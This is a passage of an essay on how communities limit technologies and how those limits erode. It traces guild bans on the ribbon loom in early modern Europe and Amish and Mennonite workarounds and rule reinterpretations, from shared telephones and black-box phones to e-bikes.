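A weaver on an ordinary hand loom made one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, which the English called the Dutch or engine loom and the Germans called the ribbon mill, let one person weave several at once. The version that reached Basel could make up to sixteen, according to Burghartz's *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of the city's economy between 1670 and 1810.

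According to a much-repeated story, the council of Danzig ordered the inventor of the loom to be secretly strangled or drowned because it feared his machine would impoverish the weavers. Karl Marx retold the story in *Capital*, taking it from an Italian book of 1636. That book's author relied on a man who claimed to have seen the machine in Danzig some fifty years earlier, so the evidence is hearsay and the killing is probably a legend. Epstein mentions no murder, only that Danzig repressed the loom around 1579. An inventor patented it in Holland in 1604, and it appeared in London around 1614.

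Leiden at first regulated the loom rather than banning it. A by-law of 5 September 1617 accepted the machine and fixed the width of ribbons woven on it. Museum De Lakenhal's *Staal van rood Ordinaris hooftlint* describes a surviving sample, a strip of red wool two centimetres wide that showed weavers the prescribed measure. On 14 March 1639 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, issued an ordinance to regulate everyone who used ribbon mills, according to the Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands' entry for the *Placaet ende ordonnantie*. Burghartz writes that the Dutch authorities tightly restricted the loom's use and strictly forbade anyone to export it. The export ban kept a profitable machine from foreign competitors and was not an act of restraint.

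London is the clearest example of members working against their own guild. According to Michael Berlin, whom Epstein quotes, "silkmen, wholesalers and master weavers" introduced the looms there during the seventeenth century. The small masters and journeymen, the rank and file of the Weavers' Company, fiercely opposed them. The looms were up to eight times as productive as traditional ones, so a master who could afford one had much to gain from ignoring his poorer colleagues. *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy*, edited by Epstein and Prak (2008), also covers the dispute, which split the guild and led to riots.

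The loom came to Basel in 1667, when Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled one out of Haarlem. The city's merchants already had experience getting around the guilds. In the late sixteenth century, guilds and clergy had defeated a plan by Protestant immigrants to build silk businesses with as many as 2,000 workers. After 1600, merchants gradually escaped the guilds' opposition by having country people weave for them, first just over the border in the bishopric of Basel and later in villages near the city.

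Hoffmann persuaded the city council to allow his loom, and by 1670 Basel had 22 of them. The guild weavers complained that year. They feared the competition, and also that the Holy Roman Empire, where people considered ribbons from these looms inferior, would ban ribbon imports from Basel. The council sided with the merchants, on the advice of a newly founded board of merchants. Burghartz attributes the decision partly to the merchants' own proposal for a new export tax on ribbons from the looms, which in effect paid for an exemption for the whole industry.

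Much of the weaving then moved to the countryside. The Historisches Museum Basel has a loom dated 1776, two metres high and 2.4 metres wide, of the kind villagers used at home. According to *Basels seidene Beziehungen zum Osmanischen Reich in Zeiten des liberalen Welthandels*, the move settled the conflict between merchants and craftsmen peacefully, though relations between rural and urban weavers stayed tense into the nineteenth century. The ribbon merchants also ignored the rule against changing trades and worked in more than one.

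In Basel, the guild weavers kept objecting, but merchants with foreign connections and a council that wanted revenue overrode them. Basel is therefore weaker evidence than London for a limit that wore down from within.

### The imperial bans

By 1685 the emperor had banned the sale within the Empire of anything made on a ribbon loom. The ban set Basel's manufacturers against one another. Franz and Adam Leisler were disparaged as newcomers by the other manufacturers, who accused them of poaching workers and undercutting prices at the fairs to win a monopoly. The accusers had only recently escaped the guild weavers' limits themselves. Now they tried to restrain competitors who were growing faster than they were, but they failed, as the guild weavers had.

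The braid-weavers of Augsburg got the emperor to renew the ban in 1719, and the campaign continued in print. A file described in the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Handwerkssachen* contains a brief on the mill looms, published there in 1720 on behalf of the braid-makers. Basel's board of merchants warned that several thousand people in the city and its villages would starve. Basel's diplomats achieved little at the court in Vienna but reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that kept the fair there open to Basel's traders. Burghartz considers the fair fundamental to their business.

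Basel became the leading seller of silk ribbon in the Empire during the 1680s, the decade of the first ban. Guild ribbon weaving meanwhile declined in Augsburg and Cologne, according to the volume edited by Epstein and Prak. The ban was easier to enforce on a weaver in an imperial city than on a foreign merchant with something to offer the Frankfurt authorities, so it may have done the most harm to the towns whose weavers wanted it.

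German governments eventually reversed the policy. A 1765 file in the Landesarchiv Sachsen-Anhalt, *Aufhebung des Verbots über Nutzung der Band- und Schnurmühlen*, covers both the end of a ban on ribbon and cord mills and a new ban on buying foreign goods for domestic use. A file in the City Archives Dresden on the return of the mills, *Die Wieder-Einführung der Band- und Schnur-Mühlen*, begins in the same year. The two measures in the first file suggest that officials now meant to protect local producers by keeping out imports rather than the machine. Prussia's king allowed the braid-makers' guilds to set up ribbon mills beside their ordinary looms. He also had to order them to stop holding such work against journeymen and apprentices, so some guild members evidently still thought it dishonourable after it became legal.

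### Did guild bans hold?

Historians disagree about how much these prohibitions mattered. Epstein argued that guilds existed mainly to train apprentices and that they spread new techniques, often without meaning to, as masters emigrated and journeymen took their skills from town to town. He thought the guilds' power to block machines "frequently illusory". In Vienna in 1736, only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. If one guild refused a machine, another was likely to adopt it, and he gave the ribbon loom as an example.

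He also questioned who had blocked new machines, and why. Clothmakers in the late thirteenth century refused the fulling mill, which pounds woven cloth to thicken it, because early mills damaged fine fabrics. They accepted it once it improved. In seventeenth-century Lyon, Italian importers of silk organised the opposition to a new loom, and in 1728 state inspectors in Languedoc destroyed machinery that artisans had devised. He argued that the guilds ended because governments abolished them by law, in 1791 in France, 1835 in England and 1869 in Germany, and not through their own failures.

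Ogilvie (2014) takes nearly the opposite view. *The Economics of Guilds* argues that guilds secured rents for their members (income above what they could have earned under competition) and passed a share to the rulers who enforced their privileges. For her book *The European Guilds* (2019), she collected 17,384 observations from 23 societies over nine centuries. Of these, 12,051 are qualitative records of particular guild actions, such as fixing prices or forbidding or permitting innovations. She concludes that guilds often blocked innovations that threatened the existing order. Guild assemblies discussed new technologies more often to oppose them than to learn how to use them.

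Ogilvie answers the argument about weak enforcement by saying that people would not have spent so much money on rules that had no effect. Craftsmen bought exemptions or moved away, and guilds paid for lawsuits, bribes and spies. Evasion pushed business into a black market, where sellers were open to extortion. Ogilvie also notes that Holland, England and Flanders had the weakest guilds and the fastest growth in Europe, though she concedes that Germany, Spain and Sweden, where guilds were strongest, had many other problems.

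Both kinds of evidence have a weakness. Ogilvie drew her database mainly from other historians' work, as an EH.Net review of *The European Guilds* points out, and those historians depended on what guilds and courts wrote down. Quarrels over machines produced petitions and judgments, but a master who quietly installed a better loom left almost no record. A count of recorded cases will therefore make guilds look more hostile to machines than they were. Epstein made this objection years before her book appeared, but most of his evidence consists of examples chosen from many towns. One of his few counts covers English patents from 1660 to 1799, fewer than a fifth of which were for saving labour. He takes this as a sign of what craftsmen preferred. But Ogilvie observes that inventors often chose patents over guilds, so patents are a doubtful guide to what guilds would accept.

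The history of the ribbon loom gives some support to each view. The imperial bans worried Basel enough that it sent diplomats to Vienna and its merchants predicted famine. Yet the bans did not stop Basel from dominating the trade. They raised the cost of using the machine, which large merchants could bear more easily than small masters.

### When towns compete

The ten masters in the worked example had no customers outside their town. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2017), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, ask what happens when guilds in different places compete. They argue that market size cannot fully explain industrialisation, because England industrialised nearly two centuries before China. Economists often cite market size because a producer needs enough customers to cover the fixed cost of new machinery. But skilled craftsmen who expected the new machines to reduce their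 earnings fought them, and their incentive to do so depended on how strongly guild-controlled places competed with one another.

Competition from other towns could change this outcome. Suppose buyers can easily turn to ribbon from elsewhere, so a small cut in price wins many new customers. The price is now 22 minus a fifth of the number of batches on sale. Ten batches still sell at 20 each. If one master adopts the machine, the price falls only to 19. He earns 84, and the others earn 19 instead of 20. If all ten adopt it, they sell 60 batches at 10 and earn 30 each after paying for the machines. Every master is better off than under the cap, so the guild has no reason to defend it. In the closed town, the masters could not have sold 60 batches at any price.

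The published model is much more detailed than this sum. Desmet and colleagues support it with historical evidence on guilds and fit it to data on competition between cities in England and China. The fitted model gives the correct dates for industrialisation in both countries. But two countries are a small sample, and England and China differed in many ways besides the spacing of their cities.

The ribbon trade fits the argument only in part. Basel sold mostly to foreigners, so its manufacturers could expand without ruining their own price, and the city gave up its limit within three years. Augsburg's weavers, who faced competition from Basel, fought harder. The extra customers in the example come from other masters, who can ask a higher authority to shut the rival out. Competition between towns undermines a guild's limit most reliably when no emperor rules them all, or when nobody can enforce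 the emperor's bans.

A guild could also keep its hold on a trade under this kind of pressure, as Basel's silk dyers did. A guild ordinance of 1655 barred merchants without guild training from employing journeymen or apprentices to dye silk. In the early eighteenth century the ribbon manufacturers complained that local dyers could not produce a good *ponceau*, a fashionable deep red, and sent much of their yarn to be dyed in Zürich, Bern, northern Italy and even Holland. The council let some firms dye particular colours themselves, but in 1745 it sided with the guild and forbade the manufacturers to dye at all.

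The dyers made other concessions. By the end of the century a master could employ considerably more workers than before, and the manufacturers had a say in prices. Burghartz knows of no further complaints after about 1750. These changes were a successful adaptation if the dyers' rules were meant to keep the trade in the hands of guild families, but an erosion of the limit if the rules were meant to keep workshops small and equal.

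## Innovation by members: devices built to fit the rule

Master weavers in London introduced the ribbon loom even though the small masters in their own guild opposed it. Amish mechanics more often keep the rule and alter the machine. In *Critical Making*, Ems describes an Indiana Amishman she calls Noah, who put a petrol engine on his corn picker in the early 1990s, when his church still expected horses and people to supply the power. He used it to pick his own corn and his brother-in-law's, and both men got into trouble. Noah told her that by the next harvest everyone had an engine on their picker.

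Noah's father had done the same thing when everyone else was husking corn by hand, and nobody seems to have copied him. Copying him would have meant adopting a new way of harvesting, whereas Noah's neighbours evidently already used mechanical pickers and only had to add an engine. This is one man's family story, but it suggests that an invention's reception depends a good deal on what the church has already accepted.

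Noah's engine broke a custom outright, but most of the devices that Amish and Mennonite mechanics build are workarounds, which deliver part of a forbidden technology's benefit while obeying the rule's wording. The process tends to start when a member has a practical problem, usually at work, and somebody alters a device until it fits the rule. A few people try it while their neighbours watch, and the leaders then tolerate it or forbid it. A tolerated device becomes ordinary, and the next person with a problem builds on it.

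The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly based on several visits to Amish farms and workshops, describes how members get permission to try a new technology. An enthusiast asks his bishop, who agrees on condition that he give it up if it turns out to harm him or others. A few members got credit cards, presumably for their businesses, and ran up debts that their families had to help them pay, so the elders ruled against the cards. According to an anecdote Kelly heard, the first people to ask for cell phones were two ministers who also worked as contractors. Their reluctant bishops suggested keeping the phones in their drivers' vans, which would serve as a mobile version of the telephone shanty at the end of an Amish driveway. This seemed to work, and others took it up.

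### What each device leaves out

Many Amish workshops run on compressed air. A diesel engine drives a compressor, which fills a large tank, and pipes carry the air to the saws, sanders and drills. Mechanics replace the electric motors in ordinary tools with air motors. The workshops therefore need no connection to the public grid, which the churches feared would tie their households to the town. The system also keeps out some devices without a separate ban, such as televisions, because compressed air cannot run them.

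Mechanics devised air power for workshops, but families found it so useful that they brought it into the house, where it drives blenders, sewing machines and washing machines. Electricity also entered the home. A dairy farmer who already ran a diesel engine to cool his milk, as Lancaster's farmers did after the bargain over bulk tanks, could easily add a small generator to charge batteries. When Kelly wrote in 2009, some families had fitted inverters that gave them ordinary 110-volt current. They used it first for special appliances such as a coffee pot, and one home had an electric copier in the living room. These homes still followed the rule against connecting to the grid, but the rule kept out much less than it once had, because a family with 110-volt current no longer needed a mechanic to convert its blender.

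The black-box phone met a narrower need. In one Indiana settlement, about 100 construction crews left for work every day and needed to make calls. Many members had already bought cell phones, and several ministers wanted them to stop, worried that private text messages could help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would tempt them with pornography. The substitute, which a business owner showed Ems on her first day of fieldwork, is a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network. The crew plugs it into the van's cigarette lighter and carries it in a plywood case. It cannot send texts or reach the internet. Its makers deliberately made it too bulky for a pocket, and because the whole crew shares it, the others can hear every call.

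The ministers hoped that the device would make individual cell phones unnecessary. Ems gives no count of cell phones before and after, but she kept meeting members who owned one against their church's rule, so the device can't have satisfied everybody. According to Amish America's *The Amish “Black Box” Phone*, growing numbers of Amish people use the device daily, and one advertisement in a Lancaster County business directory offers fax and email printing as added functions. Another vendor advertised carrying bags for it in 2014.

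Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite who rebuilds woodworking machinery in Lancaster County, brought out the Classic Word Processor in 2005, or 2004 by some accounts. Many Amish and Mennonite businesses had used word processors until manufacturers stopped making them in the late 1990s. Hoover asked people from several church groups what they wanted, and they mainly asked for spreadsheets. He removed features from free software, including the address book, because it connected to an email program. Buyers cannot add programs, so he installed 600 printer drivers to make sure the machine would work with whatever printer they had. The early advertisements promised no modem, sound, photographs or games, and the price was $798.

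The machine now runs on the Linux operating system and has programs for accounts, inventory and computer-aided design. Hoover guessed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* that he sells about 400 of the machines a year. He never asked the church for permission, which he thinks was probably a mistake. Some communities banned the machine because it was too much like a computer, and he doesn't resent them for it.

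Other businesses send email by fax. With a service called PcFreeMail, the customer writes an email address at the top of a sheet of paper and faxes it to the company, which converts it into an email. Replies arrive by fax. The customer has no screen and cannot browse the web, and his messages are not private because the company handles them. A furniture maker named Daniel signed up after his dealers moved all their ordering online. But the service could not deliver detailed drawings, so he installed a printer in his office and connected it to the dealers' computers, and they now print their orders there directly.

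A substitute used for dealing with outsiders works only as long as they accept it, as the Ontario farmers found with their milk cans. Ems describes an engine repair shop that faxed its orders for parts until its dealers refused to take them. The owner now faxes them to a local print shop, whose staff enter them on the dealers' websites for a small fee. The Classic does not connect to anything, so it is less exposed to this pressure, but it also cannot help a man whose suppliers accept orders only online.

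### Inconvenience as protection

Ems spent three years among Indiana's Amish and interviewed about 30 of their thought leaders, mostly people who ran businesses or churches. She concluded that the awkwardness of these devices protects community life, and she compares it to a speed bump. A man with a black-box phone can ring a customer, but using it for anything his church would dislike would take some trouble, and his workmates would notice. The odd equipment also marks him as Amish, to himself as well as to others. In her account, rules are only part of the system. Ministers also teach the proper use of a device in conversation, and members look to older arrangements for guidance on new ones.

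Noah's own business shows how far this reasoning can go. He had become part-owner of a construction company, which lost $200,000 because it had no proper record of its stock and sold goods too cheaply. The owners first brought in a computer that could not reach the internet. Later they wanted ordinary computers with a broadband connection. His partner Dan took the lead because Noah was by then a minister and had to set an example. Dan's father, a bishop who worked for the company, told them they could not go on like that. So they gave all the computers and software to one of their suppliers, a man of Mennonite background, by a handshake agreement, but the machines stayed on the employees' desks.

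Noah compared the arrangement to hiring a car that one is not allowed to own. He found it a bit silly and felt guilty about using the computers. When Ems suggested that the guilt might be useful because it reminded him of his values every day, he agreed that it might be.

Guilt is a much weaker restraint than a device that is physically awkward to use. A black-box phone's plywood case makes it awkward for everyone, but a computer does nothing to restrain a user who feels no guilt. Ben, the 31-year-old office manager of an Amish-owned auction firm in northern Indiana, seemed to Ems completely unconcerned about the effects of such technology. When the church objected to the firm's move from live to online auctions, the owner took on two non-Amish co-owners, who meet the staff about once a month, and the church then approved. The firm listed 11,000 items online in 2013 and expected to list 22,000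 the next year. The co-owners may have been good for the business, but it is hard to see how they slowed its use of technology.

In *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of Ems's book in Anabaptist World, David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion, described what he called an unspoken deal. Ministers preach against computers and cell phones but do little to stop business owners from using them unless someone forces the issue. In turn, the owners keep the machines simple, out of the way, or in the hands of non-Amish employees. He contrasted Ems's confidence with the view of the psychologist Charles Jantzi, who in 2017 leaned towards thinking that social media would prove a "fatal error" for the Amish. Weaver-Zercher expects them to come to terms with the internet, as they have with earlier technologies, though he grants that Amish life as it was in 2022 will disappear. Interviews from a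 few years in the 2010s cannot settle which forecast is right.

### Holmes County in 2026

Holmes County, Ohio, has a higher proportion of Amish residents than any other American county. One of its Old Order churches forbids smartphones but allows flip phones and a filtered internet connection. Daniel Wengerd, a minister who took part in those decisions, told New York Magazine that the church was not accepting whatever came along. The same article, which QOSHE excerpted in May 2026, opens with his family teasing him for having a chatbot write a valentine to his wife.

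His relative Lewis Wengerd, aged 21, works for a concrete contractor who asked him to research an excavating machine. Lewis had no computer nearby, and his church bans smartphones, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, where a chatbot answers in a synthetic voice. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells the story with some delight at the mixture of a 1960s toll-free number, a 2000s handset and a 2020s chatbot.

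Lewis gained access to a new service without altering his phone or stretching his church's rule. A flip phone lacks a smartphone's screen and apps, but it carries voice calls, and a technology company began offering the service by voice call. The church controls which devices its members carry but not what outsiders offer through them. Email by fax had earlier added a service to an older machine in the same way. Any device that keeps even a narrow channel open to the outside may later deliver more than it did when the church approved it.

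Marcus Yoder, who directs the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center in Holmes County, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish there have access to the web, and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI so far. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. According to Amish America, it is unclear how the estimate accounts for young people, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than their parents.

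The people who do use AI give the familiar commercial reason. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Dupré quotes Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication company and bids for state and federal work. With only a fax machine and voicemail, he said, "I'd have to shut my doors." None of the people the magazine interviewed used a smartphone, and they kept nearly all their digital activity at work. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman and property manager, said he could not lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, and that at home he was riding a horse or feeding chickens. This is an example of the friction Ems describes. But Lewis found that a flip phone can also reach a chatbot, and people can take flip phones home, so habit is part of what keeps John from using a chatbot in bed.

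### Whether a substitute protects the limit or prepares the next step

Substitutes have protected some limits and weakened others. A substitute could protect a limit by giving members enough of what they want that they stop asking for the rest. It could weaken a limit by leading them to want more, or by making the remaining step to the prohibited technology look small.

The best case for protection is the steel-wheeled tractor of the Groffdale Conference, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite church with members in Iowa. When the church accepted tractors for field work, it required steel wheels for much the same reason as the Old Colony settlers in Belize. Religion Clause's *Road Protection Law Would Infringe Mennonites' Religious Beliefs* (2009) reports that a sociologist told a county hearing the church feared rubber tyres would eventually lead to cars. In *Mitchell Cnty. v. Matthew Hoover Zimmerman*,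 Justice Mansfield (2012) noted that the practice was at least forty years old and that members still travelled by horse and buggy. They had widened the steel cleats and mounted them on rubber belts to spare the roads, but steel still had to touch the ground. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the county could not apply its ban on such wheels to them.

Steel wheels make a tractor too uncomfortable on the road to serve as a car. Some Amish churches allowed tractors without requiring steel wheels. According to Amish365, settlements at Garnett and Partridge in Kansas and at Oakland in Maryland adopted tractors for farming, and members soon found them handy for errands. Amish America's *Amish in Kansas Guide (15 Communities)* confirms that Garnett now permits tractors for travel.

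Communities do not always keep steel wheels, however. The Amish at Yoder, Kansas, changed from steel wheels to air-filled tyres, as The Sentinel-Record's *Migrations settle differences without conflict for Amish* reports, and some families left for a stricter community that allowed no tractors at all. In Oklahoma, where Amish leaders voted in 1994 to let farmers work the hard soil with tractors, opponents also moved away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tractors Plow a Furrow Between the Amish* (1995). Such departures can make one concession lead to another, even if the machine itself does not make members want more technology, because the people most likely to vote against the next request have gone.

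In Hoover's experience, computers built for these communities have led to drift more often than they have prevented it. Some communities banned his machine, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that more often they started with it and grew dissatisfied because he would not let them add programs. "So they made their own and eventually drifted into the internet world," he said. The trade journal advertisements that Ems collected in 2014 fit his account. A rival line called Deskmate ran Windows and could form a local network, and one model looked like a tablet. The seller of another machine, the Guardian, offered to help customers move from paper to electronic accounts and advertised its expertise in networking. Hoover believes that his own machine has outlasted most competitors because he refused to change it. However, he competes with these sellers, and he cannot know what his former customers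 would have done if he had never sold them a computer.

Some suppliers hope that a restricted service will lead members to adopt the full technology. The owner of the print shop in northern Indiana, who was not Amish but had Amish grandparents, offered to put furniture makers' catalogues online behind a password, and regarded this as a necessary step towards full use of the internet. He planned to build a sample website with one client's furniture, expecting that the client would eventually want his own site. He also told Ems about a bishop who had left a merchants' association because it listed its members on the web. About twenty years later the bishop's business had its own website, through a son who was not Amish.

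Amish churches have not yet settled whether to accept e-bikes. About 65 per cent of the 300 or so church districts in the Holmes County area allowed them in 2023, by Yoder's estimate in Ideastream Public Media's *Amish people are riding eBikes in Holmes and Wayne counties* (2023). Amish America's *Ohio’s Amish Country* reports that one manufacturer told Forbes it had sold about 10,000 in the county over ten years. David Kline, a bishop whose church permits e-bikes, says the first to use them were men who worked five to ten miles from home. Yoder calls them "a good balance" in Electrek's *Believe it or not, more Amish than ever are switching to electric* (2025).

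Mart Miller, an Old Order bishop near Mount Hope, thinks e-bikes "will eventually lead to the car". Jalopnik's *Some Amish Communities Are Adopting E-Bikes Instead Of Horses* quotes his argument that some parents no longer own a horse and buggy, so their children will not learn to drive one. If he is right, the e-bike weakens the limit on cars by making the old alternative disappear. A family without a horse that later needs to carry four people to church in the rain cannot simply go back to the buggy.

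Miller's prediction is useful because it is testable. If riders mostly use e-bikes for trips they used to make in hired vans, the bikes may help the limit by keeping people closer to home. If e-bikes mostly replace buggies, the number of households with a horse should fall, and fall faster in districts that allow e-bikes than in those that don't. Your Ohio News' *Hiner, Holmes Commissioners discuss improving e-bike safety* reports that one participant in road safety talks with the Holmes County commissioners had the impression that there were fewer buggies on the roads than before, but nobody there offered a count of horses.

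Even good counts could be misleading, because the districts that accept a substitute are probably those whose members already wanted the technology it replaces. Suppose a researcher followed 200 districts for ten years, 100 that had allowed plain computers like Hoover's and 100 that had not, and recorded how many later accepted the internet. The invented figures below show one possible result.

| Type of district | Accepted the internet after allowing plain computers | Accepted the internet after refusing plain computers |
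|---|---|---|
| Mostly business owners | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Mostly farmers | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All districts | 41 of 100 (41%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

Among business districts, those with plain computers were less likely to accept the internet than those without, and the same is true among farming districts. The totals in the bottom row make it seem that plain computers nearly doubled the chance of acceptance, because most of the districts that allowed them were full of business owners, who were under more pressure to go online anyway. Hoover's observation that his customers often drifted onto the internet can mislead in the same way. So can the long survival of steel wheels, since a church that insists on them may be one that would have kept cars out regardless.

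To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare districts that were alike in trade and strictness before the device arrived, and revisit them for years afterwards. In *Virtually Amish*, a review of Ems's book, Nolt (2023) similarly wrote that it would be valuable to turn her study into a longitudinal one. A researcher might begin with Hoover's sales. If he has kept records of where his few thousand machines went, they would show which communities bought the Classic and when. The researcher could then visit those communities and the ones that banned it to see who is online now.

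## Reinterpretation: how a rule keeps its words and loses its force

Hoover altered a computer to fit his customers' rules. A community can also leave the machine as it is and change what the rule covers. It can move the line between permitted and forbidden uses, or keep the line and stop correcting people who cross it. It can adopt a new rule that matches what members already do, or allow an exception because strict obedience seems to defeat the rule's purpose. In all these cases members can still say that they keep the old limit, and for some of them this is true.

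### Redrawing a distinction: the Amish telephone

Telephone service spread quickly through rural Lancaster County around 1900, after Bell's main patents had expired. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, counts fourteen companies that local promoters founded and developed between 1898 and 1912. Farmers also built their own lines by stringing wire between fence posts. Four to six households shared each of these party lines, and anyone on the line could listen in on a neighbour's call. Some Old Order Amish families had telephones at home before their church took a position.

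Umble attributes the churches' unease to *Gelassenheit*, a yielding to God, the church and tradition that Old Order people expressed more through their way of life than through doctrine. They practised it in worship, visiting and even silence, mostly in one another's homes. A telephone drew conversation away from these meetings and towards the outside world.

The Amish telephone ban followed a quarrel over gossip in about 1910. In an Amish man's account, printed in Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, two women were talking about a third over the line while she listened on her own telephone. The dispute came before the church, and the bishops and ministers decided that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Some members refused to give theirs up, and the church lost a fifth of its membership in a split that year, though the group that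 left has always put more weight on a disagreement about shunning. MAP Ministry's *History of the Amish (Part 10)* adds that this group accepted electricity and later cars, and that its departure helped the majority agree on firmer rules.

The church had taken telephones out of members' houses, but members could still make calls. Nolt writes that access seemed obviously useful in some cases, so families jointly put up booths at the ends of farm lanes. Kollmorgen spent four months in the settlement in 1940 as a researcher for the US Department of Agriculture, and reports in *Culture of a Contemporary Rural Community* (1942) that the church still forbade members to own telephones but let them use the many public telephone stations in the neighbourhood.

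Some businessmen tested this line. One reportedly kept a telephone in an outdoor toilet near his feed mill until the church disciplined him. Another, who ran a large limestone quarry, had one in a small shack near his office, listed under a helper's name. He got into serious trouble when the listing was changed to his own name, which made him the owner but did not let him make any more calls than before. The church had not excommunicated him when Kollmorgen wrote.

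Ten years later, the churches judged a telephone by whether it was shared and where it stood, rather than by whether a member owned it. By 1950, according to Kevin Miller's *Technological Prudence* (2011), most Old Order districts let members, including ministers, own a telephone if several families shared it and it stood away from the house. A caller therefore had to walk to the telephone, and other families might be waiting for it. Moses, a young Amishman in Maryland, told Miller that people who have to walk a quarter of a mile to a telephone use it less.

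Some communities specified how inconvenient a telephone had to be. In St. Mary's County, Maryland, Amish and Old Order Mennonite families had at least twelve hidden telephone booths, including an old oil tank in the woods and a former chicken coop, according to The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006). The booths could not be too close to a house, and the telephones could not have amplified ringers, because either would have turned a booth telephone into a house telephone.

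Telephones then moved closer to the workshop, as more men left farming for trades in which customers expected to reach them. The Los Angeles Times' *Mystrey of the Amish Telephone* (1996) describes rules that still kept telephones out of homes and shops but allowed them in outbuildings. One quilt shop had its booth outside, close enough for a visitor to hear the telephone from the store. By 2011, Miller reported that telephones were commonly kept in sheds beside woodworking and metalworking shops, and sometimes in the shops themselves. In practice, the rule now distinguished between home and business, and from the early 1990s building contractors used that distinction to justify mobile phones as well.

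A telephone beside one man's workshop presumably serves mainly that man, so this step gave up much of what sharing had protected. It also shortened the walk to the telephone, because many Amish workshops stand next to the owner's house. Nolt points out that a district can reaffirm its ban on home telephones without saying how far away a telephone must be. A telephone at the end of the lane would satisfy such a ban, and one in a shop a few steps from the kitchen might too. The arrangement was still inconvenient for the owners. Nolt found Amish businesses whose advertisements gave 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, because that was when the owner stood by an outdoor telephone.

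Not every church followed this path. The Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York never speak into a telephone and instead ask neighbours to make calls for them.

### Whether the telephone rule survived

Umble's book *Holding the Line* (1996) follows these disputes from the early twentieth century to the 1990s. Atwood, who reviewed it for *The Annals of Iowa*, reads it as showing that most Amish gradually came to see the telephone as a way to keep in touch with distant relatives and do business, while the ban on home telephones preserved some separation from the outside world. Miller, who is more enthusiastic, argues that the community would have broken apart if its attitude had been rigid rather than flexible.

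Flexibility cannot be the whole explanation, because some churches that revised their limits soon had none left. Atwood describes such a case among the Amish Mennonites near Kalona, Iowa. In 1906 church leaders wanted members on one telephone line to dissociate themselves from the non-Amish people in a telephone cooperative, so the members became "donors" to the system instead of legal members of it. The dispute continued, and in 1912 a minister dismissed two people from his congregation. The uproar split several congregations by 1914. Three years later the minister's congregation, Lower Deer Creek, had a telephone in its church building and owned stock in a non-Amish switchboard company.

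The Iowa distinction concerned a person's legal relation to a company. It probably did not change how often a donor used the telephone or whom he talked to. The Lancaster rule governed where a telephone could be, which affected every call.

Jonas Martin, bishop of the Old Order Mennonites of Lancaster County, ruled in 1905 that members should not own telephone stock, but he let them keep their telephones. In 1907 the oldest and most conservative deacon in his district begged him to avoid a split. Under the resulting compromise, according to Invention & Technology, "they that want to telephone can go and telephone and pay for it", while ministers had to do without. Miller reports that most congregations lifted the restriction on ministers only in the 1990s. That restriction lasted more than eighty years but never kept telephones out of most households, so how long it lasted is poor evidence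 that the church had limited the telephone.

Allowing telephones in the home doesn't necessarily lead a church to abandon its other limits, either. The New Order Amish, who separated from the Old Order in the 1960s and 1970s, have allowed home telephones from the beginning. A bishop whose district had permitted one per household since 1964 told Miller nearly fifty years later that his congregations were considering a ban on phones with video and internet access.

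Whether the Old Order's telephone ban still works depends on which of the original worries we consider. If the ban was meant to keep outside voices and idle talk from interrupting family life, keeping the telephone in a shed still does that fairly well. But the telephone in the shop has undone much of the ban if the aim was to limit dealings with outsiders, since they are the people the shopkeeper wants to hear from.

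### Leaving a rule unenforced

The Lancaster churches changed their limits but still disciplined people who exceeded them. Some Old Colony Mennonite leaders no longer did so in 2009, when Fast spent a month in Mexico and a month in Bolivia. On one colony, she watched a preacher's wife connect a battery to a light bulb. "We're not supposed to have these lights," the woman said calmly, and went on. Fast first thought that a rule had little effect on behaviour if a preacher's own household could break it openly. The sermon about harvesting with horses puzzled her just as much. She believes the ministers knew as well as anyone that nobody would obey.

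She nevertheless came to think such rules are useful. The reminder about horses showed the congregation that somebody was looking after the tradition, that the practice had changed and that the colony had not fallen apart. In her view, preachers hold members to the tradition by bringing it up, even when they cannot make anyone follow it. Members take part too, by complaining about rules, comparing their colony with the next one and gossiping about neighbours who do things differently. A village undertaker in Bolivia, who came from a colony in Mexico, at first kept quiet about her experience because she knew people would notice if she dressed a body in the Mexican way.

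Fast draws on the anthropologist Anna Sofia Hedberg, who studied another Old Colony settlement in Bolivia for *Outside the World* (2007). Hedberg argues that people can disobey a rule without making it meaningless. A rule that nobody ever broke would hardly exist as a rule, and members who break one in a recognised way show that they know it is there. Hedberg and Fast both hold that people argue over the rules because they are still trying to maintain the old order, whereas earlier scholars had treated such arguments as a sign that it was crumbling.

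This is a useful correction to the view that every breach is a step towards collapse. The preacher's wife could have said nothing, or said that battery lights were nobody's business. By naming the rule, she accepted that the church had the right to make it. But the argument treats disobedience as confirming the rule, and obedience would confirm it too, which is the same weakness as in Kraybill's defence of the hired van. Hedberg and Fast explain how a community holds together, and a community can hold together after a particular limit has stopped preventing anything, as the rule about horses had.

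Some Old Colony disputes have also ended with the rule defeated. At Sabinal, the struggling colony in the Mexican desert, some residents wanted to accept grid electricity but keep refusing vehicles. Even they expected vehicles to follow, because neighbouring colonies that tried the same compromise had soon begun to drive. Fast also heard a visiting bishop from Bolivia weep as he told the congregation that members of his former colony in Paraguay had brought in electricity while he was away. He and his supporters left to found a stricter colony because they saw the breach as a rejection of the church's teaching and his leadership.

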